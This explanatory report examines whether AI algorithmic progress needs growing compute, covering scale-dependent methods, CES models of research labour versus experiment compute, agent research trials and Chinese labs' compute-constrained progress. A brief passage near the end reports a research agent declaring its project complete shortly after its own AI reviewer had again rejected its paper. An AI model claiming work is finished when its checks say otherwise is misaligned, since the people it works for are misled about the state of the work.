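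Sanderson and colleagues call the last two changes compute-dependent because they went from harmful to roughly neutral. But neither reached a gain above 1, so the experiment did not show that they help at large scale. The supposedly compute-independent changes also fit their label poorly, because their combined gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The larger model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 compared with 3.542), which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition, yet the reported gain is 0.96. Because the experiment tested only two model sizes, it is weak evidence about scale dependence.

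It is also unclear whether post-training gains grow with scale. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably does work better in larger models. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off earlier. But no study gives the gain as a function of compute. A clean experiment would be hard to design, since reinforcement learning comes after several other stages that also affect the result. Some gains may shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering training text helped when compute was scarce, but using all the text was best when compute was plentiful.

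Small experiments can sometimes reveal an innovation that pays off mainly at large scale. The Transformer was already far ahead of its rivals in the experiments that introduced it, which used very little compute by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some innovations may look modest or even harmful in small tests, yet they detected the Transformer's steeper scaling curve with runs of about 10¹⁷ FLOP or less. If such curves are reliable, labs can use small experiments to identify methods worth scaling up. Otherwise, they need larger tests, and the reconstruction of past progress from these curves is also doubtful.

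### What better algorithms are worth without more compute

The usual formula for effective compute treats algorithms and compute symmetrically. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with an extreme case in which algorithms need compute to be useful. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, T training compute and C capability, measured so that it would rise in proportion to compute if algorithms never changed:

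Usual model: C = A × T

Extreme case: C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. The table starts with A = 100 and T = 10, so algorithms are well ahead of the compute available to use them.

| | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: A = 100, T = 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ten times the compute: A = 100, T = 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tenfold better algorithms: A = 1,000, T = 10 | 10,000 | 100 |

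Tenfold compute multiplies capability by 10 in the usual model and by 100 in the extreme case. Better algorithms alone multiply capability by 10 in the usual model but add nothing in the extreme case, where capability can't exceed T². Once T reaches 100, compute matches algorithms, and another tenfold increase in compute raises capability only tenfold unless algorithms improve too.

The measured curves lie between these cases. Increasing a Transformer's compute 10-fold has the same effect as increasing an LSTM's about 24-fold, compared with 10-fold in the usual model and 100-fold in the extreme one. Better algorithms also helped without more compute. Even at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

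Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong, which is too strong for an extrapolation from such small runs. But the objection does affect Cunningham and colleagues' own calculations. They have direct estimates of how capability responds to training compute, and they assume that capability responds equally to better algorithms. In the extreme case, while algorithms are ahead, 1% more compute raises capability by 2%, and a 1% improvement in algorithms doesn't raise it at all. If real progress is partly like this, their method could overestimate what better algorithms would achieve without more compute.

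Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare algorithmic progress with and without growth in training compute. As compute grew, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the Transformer, so progress after its introduction would have been much slower than the 13-month doubling time implies.

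Cunningham and colleagues also respond to this pessimistic reading. Labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A lab that expects ten times the compute next year has little reason to look for methods that help only small models, an example of what economists call directed technical change. If compute stopped growing, researchers or AI systems could try to get more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. If this explanation is right, the historical record understates what research can achieve with fixed compute.

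This reply has some support, because Gundlach and colleagues tested components that became standard in large models and so would probably have left out a method that helped only small ones. But nobody has shown that many such methods exist. Academic researchers have long had reason to look for them, although those who want developers to adopt their ideas also have reason to prefer methods that scale. The reply is a good reason not to treat past progress at small scale as an upper limit, but it doesn't show how much faster progress would be.

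Forethought adds that each new level of compute may make a different set of improvements possible. If so, how quickly researchers found improvements at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence of how quickly they would find them if compute stopped growing at 10²⁷ or 10³². Progress with fixed compute could be slower or faster than the historical estimate.

The rate at which training becomes more efficient matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. One proposal that Forethought discusses would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After five years, a run at the limit could do what would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the original methods. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months, the figure would be about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap would hold back capabilities for longer.

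Scale dependence would also make it harder to suppress new algorithms while compute keeps growing. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would outperform the LSTM by so much at current scales that someone would notice.

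## Whether more researchers, human or AI, can make up for scarce compute

AI agents could soon make research labour far more plentiful than the chips it needs for experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands frontier companies now employ. If research labour grew a thousandfold while experiment compute stayed the same, algorithms might improve far faster, or most of the new researchers might have to wait for chips.

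### Research as a mix of labour and compute

Economists often use a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research it looks like this:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to today, so each now equals 1. The weight α is the current elasticity of Y with respect to K, and 1 − α is the current elasticity of Y with respect to L. With equal weights, both are 0.5.

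The substitution parameter, ρ, determines what happens when one input grows much more than the other. If ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and a fixed amount of labour can always replace a unit of compute. If ρ is 0, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case, the elasticities never change, so every tenfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by the same factor. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one increasingly limits the result. At the extreme, extra labour is useless without extra compute, just as extra bus drivers are useless without extra buses.

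Any negative ρ puts a ceiling on what labour can achieve alone. Take ρ = −0.2, equal weights and today's compute. As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks, from 1 today to 0.25 with a thousand times the labour and 0.1 with a hundred thousand times. With unlimited labour it reaches zero, which leaves only the compute term:

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

So an unlimited supply of researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast. The "about 30 times" ceiling often cited in debates about compute bottlenecks comes from this result. The table shows how quickly the pace approaches the ceiling and how strongly the results depend on ρ.

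| Research labour, with compute fixed | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

With equal weights, the same numbers apply if compute grows and the number of researchers stays fixed. Unlimited compute would make progress at most 32 times as fast when ρ is −0.2. The lab could run every experiment at full size and get the results immediately, but its researchers would still have to decide what to test and work out what the results meant.

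The weights are probably not equal. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to its elasticity, so its spending roughly reflects what it believes the weights are. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling for unlimited labour falls from 32 to 7.6, and the ceiling for unlimited compute rises to 243. The choice of α matters as much as the choice of ρ but gets much less attention.

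The formula also shows how much research labour could make up for lost compute. With equal weights, a lab that loses three-quarters of its experiment compute needs 4 times the research labour to keep up its old pace if ρ is 0, about 7 times if ρ is −0.2 and about 29 times if ρ is −0.4. No number of researchers is enough if the lab loses more than 31/32 of its experiment compute when ρ is −0.2, or more than about five-sixths when ρ is −0.4.

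AI researchers also run on chips. If a thousandfold increase in labour takes half the compute that used to go to experiments, the gain at ρ = −0.2 falls from 10-fold to 6-fold.

### What labs' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour and compute replace each other at frontier labs. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling on the progress that adding labour can produce with fixed compute. For ρ = −0.2, σ is 0.83.

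Their method relies on relative prices. Compute has become much cheaper while researchers' wages have risen. A lab that can easily replace people with compute should respond by using much more compute per person, while a lab that needs the two in fixed proportions should not change the mix at all. In the model,

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, compute per employee quadruples.

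Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

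The regression has two versions. The simpler one uses unadjusted research compute. The other assumes that researchers need near-frontier experiments, and that the number they can run depends on research compute divided by the compute of the lab's training runs. In this version, a better algorithm does not let a lab run more experiments, because it makes the experiments and the frontier model more efficient by the same factor.

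| Data used | σ, using research compute | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions give opposite answers. With compute as the input, σ is 2.58, which means researchers can easily make up for scarce compute. With near-frontier experiments as the input, σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments. The answers differ because training runs have grown much faster than compute has become cheaper. Relative to a researcher, a unit of compute now costs much less, but a near-frontier experiment costs much more. Labs devoted a growing share of their spending to compute,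 which looks like substitution towards a cheaper input in the first version and dependence on a more expensive one in the second.

Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right. They note that if raw compute were the correct input, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed drastically. The near-frontier version, however, has weaker data. Research compute is assumed to be always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The same series also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the fit looks almost perfect. Getting the ratio wrong would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

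The simpler version's result is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89. Because this is below 1, it implies a ceiling, though a very high one of roughly 325 times today's pace with equal weights. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.65, so it can't rule out a value below 1 either. The four companies in the data all scaled up at the same time, so they provide little independent variation.

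### Whether experiments have to grow with the frontier

The case for a compute bottleneck starts from the fact that small tests can mislead. If a convincing test needs, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run, then convincing tests need more compute as that run grows. Ideas also get harder to find, so a lab needs more tests to make the same amount of progress. Past a certain point, better researchers can't get more progress from the same chips.

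Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They conclude from the limited data that software alone could not drive an explosive acceleration if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and further work might improve these extrapolations. Many models of AI progress leave out compute bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, addresses only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour, and acknowledges that its model can't show when a shortage of experiment compute would prevent an acceleration.

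Epoch AI has used the CES formula to argue that the bottleneck could be severe. It cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, to a ceiling of about 6 times today's pace. Tom Davidson replies in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15. These would cap progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's pace, but he doubts they apply to AI research.

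Those estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase in labour means extrapolating far beyond the data. They also measure the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones, who may matter much more in research than in a factory. They usually cover only a year or so. Over decades, economies behave more as if ρ were 0, perhaps because businesses gradually find ways of working that make better use of whatever is abundant. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work this way in days or weeks.

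He also disputes the premise that experiments stay scarce. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. This doesn't help if only near-frontier experiments are useful, but Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that. Researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. And over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world had enough compute for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these had been essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

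The historical argument is weaker than it looks. The number of near-frontier experiments a leading lab can run matters more than the world's total. OpenAI's compute recently grew about as fast as the largest training runs, so the number it could run may have stayed roughly constant while its staff grew. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also too rough to show whether it slowed. Part of the measured progress may come from scale-dependent innovations, which save more compute as training runs grow, even if nobody finds anything new.

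Davidson puts the most weight on two other arguments. First, vast numbers of excellent researchers could do so much with a fixed supply of chips that he thinks a ceiling below 10 times today's pace is implausible, and even one below 30 times is hard to believe. They could design much more informative experiments, stop unpromising runs early, make all their software more efficient and come up with better ideas. They could also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Second, labs could choose whichever route to better AI needed the least compute, so a bottleneck would have to affect every route.

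These arguments lead Davidson to put ρ between −0.2 and 0, mostly because of his intuition about the maximum speed. Someone who finds a tenfold ceiling believable has no reason to accept that range, and Davidson says a sceptic could reasonably take this position. He also gives a toy example in which unlimited AI researchers simulate experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though he doesn't claim this is practical. It would also save no compute, since the AI researchers' thinking runs on chips and would take far more operations than the experiment itself.

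Davidson concludes that compute bottlenecks probably wouldn't matter much in the early stages of an acceleration, when labour has grown 10-fold to 1,000-fold. The table above supports this for the first tenfold increase, where ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2 give nearly the same pace, but at 1,000-fold they differ by a factor of three. Overall, he estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

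### Three imaginary companies

If nobody can observe a lab with a thousand times more research labour, perhaps it helps to imagine one with much less. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three companies that get the same total amount of compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
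| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab | Like a frontier lab after rapid hiring | Like the 100 best in the world |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp represents a frontier lab in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same lab after it has automated its research. Its 50 years stand for one year of work by AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp's researchers are fewer, less talented and in effect 50 times slower than NormalCorp's.

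Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of a year. They argue that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and more likely 20 times. Anyone who thinks compute would hold AutomatedCorp back has to explain why adding labour would speed up progress so much less than removing it would slow progress down.

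The CES formula with a negative ρ gives such an explanation. To allow for the difficulty of working in parallel, Greenblatt and Lifland count 5 times the staff as about 3 times the labour in the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and 50 times the staff as about 3 times the labour in the step to AutomatedCorp. Each step also includes a 50-fold difference in time, so it multiplies labour by about 160, ignoring quality. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, dividing labour by 160 makes progress 23 times slower, but multiplying it by 160 makes progress only 7 times faster. The two steps change progress by the same factor only if ρ is 0.

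Greenblatt and Lifland consider this objection by comparing AI research to growing wheat with land and water. On the same land, a farmer with a hundredth of the water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the water barely helps. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the compute used for it has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without progress stalling. They think it would be a coincidence if today's number, speed and quality of researchers were exactly the point beyond which more stopped helping.

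In the online discussion of *Slow corporations*, one critic objected that the argument attacks a straw man. On the near-frontier view, the scarce input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest runs, and that number did not grow by seven orders of magnitude. Researchers could hardly have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, because those models aren't capable enough to show whether such methods work. One reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, and run many experiments near that size. It would give up perhaps three orders of magnitude of training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but might gain more than that from faster research.

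Another critic argued that SlowCorp is an unfair comparison because current research methods are adapted to the current ratio of people to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher and no established way to use them. If the field had always had so few people and so many chips, it would have developed training runs that finish in a day and software that tunes and compares models automatically. SlowCorp has both less labour and the wrong methods, whereas AutomatedCorp would have plenty of time to adapt its methods. The gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp therefore overstates the benefit of extra labour. The critic added that he could not imagine a world with those adapted methods well enough to have any intuition about it.

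Several commenters also doubted that AI researchers could work in parallel so effectively. A thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and somebody would have to manage them all. Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario already assumes heavy losses of this kind, and most of its extra labour comes from AIs thinking faster. But that speed only helps if they have something useful to think about between experiments, and one commenter suspected that spending longer planning an experiment has steeply diminishing returns.

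### Asking researchers

Labs could get better evidence by surveying their research managers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking how much more progress the managers would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. They would prefer an experiment in which a lab randomly varies how much labour and compute each team gets, but recognise that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour.

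Answers to the doubling questions would show which input matters more at the moment, but they would reveal little about the ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0, 1.40 times if ρ is −0.2 and 1.38 times if ρ is −0.4, and no manager could tell those speeds apart. Only questions about very large changes would distinguish these values of ρ, and managers know least about such changes.

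The closest existing results are about researchers' talent. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was 6 times as fast. If they had a fixed supply of compute in mind, this counts against a severe bottleneck. With equal weights, a sixfold speed-up is just above the ceiling for ρ = −0.4, and for ρ = −0.2 it would take about 100 times the labour. But eight people's guesses about a hypothetical lab are weak evidence, and the question wasn't about compute.

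### What research agents run short of

Researchers can now get some direct evidence by giving AI agents compute and seeing what they do with it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

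METR compared how much improvement money buys when spent on agents and when spent on people. It estimated that a 1% speed-up takes a human about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and the use of 32 H100s, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human achieve the same improvement, with the agent achieving more on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones.

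| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no improvements that held up on retesting. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300 on METR's main estimate. The newer models kept improving past their horizons, on budgets into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added about the same gain as the one before, so each extra dollar added less. In total, Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50–60% of these gains came from changes worth adopting.

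The agents had more chips than they could use well, even though experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. One training run takes about a fifth of an H100-hour, or 40 cents at $2 an hour. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. One of the two human contestants, who set 25 of the 82 records between them, said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute in total.

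METR attributes this to agents being able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, more money mostly pays for further searches for the same kinds. This limits what AI labour can do even when compute is plentiful. The formula can't represent that limit with any value of ρ, because it treats an hour of agent work as interchangeable with an hour of human work. But we can't learn from NanoGPT what happens when compute is scarce. At the frontier, a single convincing test can cost millions of dollars, so the balance between labour and compute could be quite different. METR also tested agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better.

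In both case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent given an open-ended research project also finished with more than half of its budget for running the model unspent, so more compute would not have helped either agent much. One agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never changed its approach again, although it had 110 hours left. The other declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected its paper again.

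When agents do have a steady supply of worthwhile experiments, they spend most of their time waiting for results. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that spent about four days improving how a model is trained after pre-training. The chips cost $10,800, and running the agents accounted for only 9% of the total cost. The agents spent 3.6% of their time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. Even agents that reasoned instantly would have finished less than 4% sooner. Better agents might still have made a difference by choosing fewer or more informative experiments.

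### How much more productive AI would have to make research

Even with fixed compute, progress could keep accelerating if each improvement in AI made research sufficiently more productive. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of how large that effect would have to be. In their model, a self-sustaining acceleration needs the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software progress) > 1

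The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimate assumes that both have grown threefold a year, which makthe return 1. It also assumes that each natural-log unit of software progress adds 6.5 ECI points, a figure borrowed from the effect of training compute. A model that scores one ECI point higher would then have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

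To see how close AI is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. When the earlier model came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey by Anthropic, its staff reported being about 4 times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be 4.4% a point.

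Even the 9% probably overstates the effect on research as a whole, because a researcher who works 4 times as fast still has to wait for experiments. In the CES formula with ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, four times the labour makes progress only 1.9 times as fast, or about 4% faster for each of the 16 points.

The threshold is also uncertain. Multiplying the first and last quantities effectively cancels out the slope of 6.5, so the threshold is the growth rate of research effort (1.1 natural-log units a year if it triples) divided by the ECI points that better software adds each year. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that software adds about 7 points a year. If it adds only 4 of the observed 14 points, the threshold is 27%. If it has recently added nearly all 14, because training compute has barely grown, the threshold is about 8%, and the 9% estimate would just exceed it. But research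 effort has probably been growing faster than threefold a year since labs began using agents heavily, which would raise the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A compute bottleneck would counteract this rise as AI labour became more abundant. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, 1% more labour makes progress 0.5% faster today. If labour grew 100-fold with no extra compute for experiments, the same 1% increase would make progress less than 0.3% faster.

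## What developers with less compute have achieved

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have had to work with far less compute than their American rivals. Their record is the best available evidence of what capable researchers can do with few chips, because no frontier lab is going to give up most of its own to test how much its research slows. However, Chinese developers also learn a lot from competitors who have many chips.

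### How large the gap is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Chinese share includes chips made in China and smuggled ones. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in an estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total.

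Chinese-made chips don't fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, Epoch AI guesses that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones.

The differences between individual companies are even larger. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. According to one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

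The most reliable figures for R&D compute are those Denain and Wu took from stock-market filings. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, 23 times what Z.ai spent in the year to mid-2025 and 35 times what MiniMax spent in the year to September 2025. Z.ai's figure excludes hardware it owns, so the true ratio is probably somewhat below 23. Neither filing covers DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose models are among China's best.

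### What Chinese labs have built

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $5.6 million. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Sanderson and colleagues describe as comparable to V3 or worse.

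The GPU-hours for V3 cover only the model's own training. If that run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at MiniMax or Z.ai, DeepSeek used 12 to 23 million GPU-hours on R&D in total.

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for several Chinese and American models. Those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
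| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the training compute. DeepSeek gained 13 points between V3 and V3.2, nearly matching the frontier's pace, while its training compute rose by only 27%. A tenfold increase in training compute adds 9 to 15 points, so a 27% increase would add between 1 and 2. Nearly all the gain must have come from better methods and from letting the model reason before it answers.

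A shortage of compute may have encouraged some of these methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that labs short of compute have more reason to gamble on unusual ideas that could save a lot of it, while a lab with an enormous training run has more to lose if the idea fails. For example, Moonshot trained a reasoning model to work directly in a 4-bit number format, which makes it cheaper to run (Brookings, *China is running multiple AI races*).

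Still, DeepSeek's chief executive thought his company needed advanced chips. He said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted by Sanderson and colleagues). He had an obvious interest in looser export controls, but he also ran one of the most compute-efficient labs in the world.

### How far behind they are

American companies have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

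A related measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the record-holding model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the earlier record holder, the lag rises to six months.

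The average gap in capability was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the four-month figure seems to understate the lag. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of the open-weight models may have inflated the lag on private tests.

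Cyber capabilities are a useful check because testers can measure them on tasks that developers haven't seen. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack alone, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

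AISI warned that this narrowing might not continue, because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and nobody knew how soon open-weight models would match them. Later results support the warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

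### Why followers can stay close

A lag of a few months seems to suggest that a tenfold difference in compute hardly matters. But the length of the lag also depends on how fast methods improve. MIRI's median estimate was that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16-fold a year, which means it falls tenfold in ten months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be ten months behind, even if compute mattered as much as scaling laws imply. At MIRI's faster rate of 60-fold a year, it would be less than seven months behind. (The argument is partly circular, because these rates come from watching followers catch up.)

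A tenfold difference in training compute should be worth about 9 to 15 ECI points, and the measured capability gap between open-weight and closed models is 8 points or a little more. So here too, followers have probably made up some of their disadvantage, but much less than the short lag suggests.

Developers with less compute can make progress partly through distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. It says MiniMax alone extracted over 13 million exchanges, which Epoch AI thinks could amount to 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to a smaller model.

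How much compute distillation saves depends on the skill. Researchers distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Without distillation, matching the resulting models would have taken orders of magnitude more pre-training compute on a mathematics test and several times more on a science test. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but probably not tenfold.

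Distillation transfers less ability to very small models. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, while models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get good results across many kinds of task, and a leader can prevent others from distilling its best model by keeping it private. Brookings considers distillation only a partial explanation for the Chinese results.

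Followers can also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024, several labs built their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though the o1 figure is little more than a guess. Chinese labs copy from one another too, since most of them publish their weights. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China, Luong (2026) credits this openness with keeping them close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute.

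But copying helps close a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Leaders read DeepSeek's papers too, and if both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold difference in compute remains. An innovation that works better at scale can even widen the gap, as Gundlach and colleagues' results on small developers imply. MiniMax and Z.ai also still have to do many experiments of their own, despite copying.

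Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it acknowledges is limited, that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, although a big enough breakthrough could change that. Leading American labs pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, so some of their advantage may come from talent.

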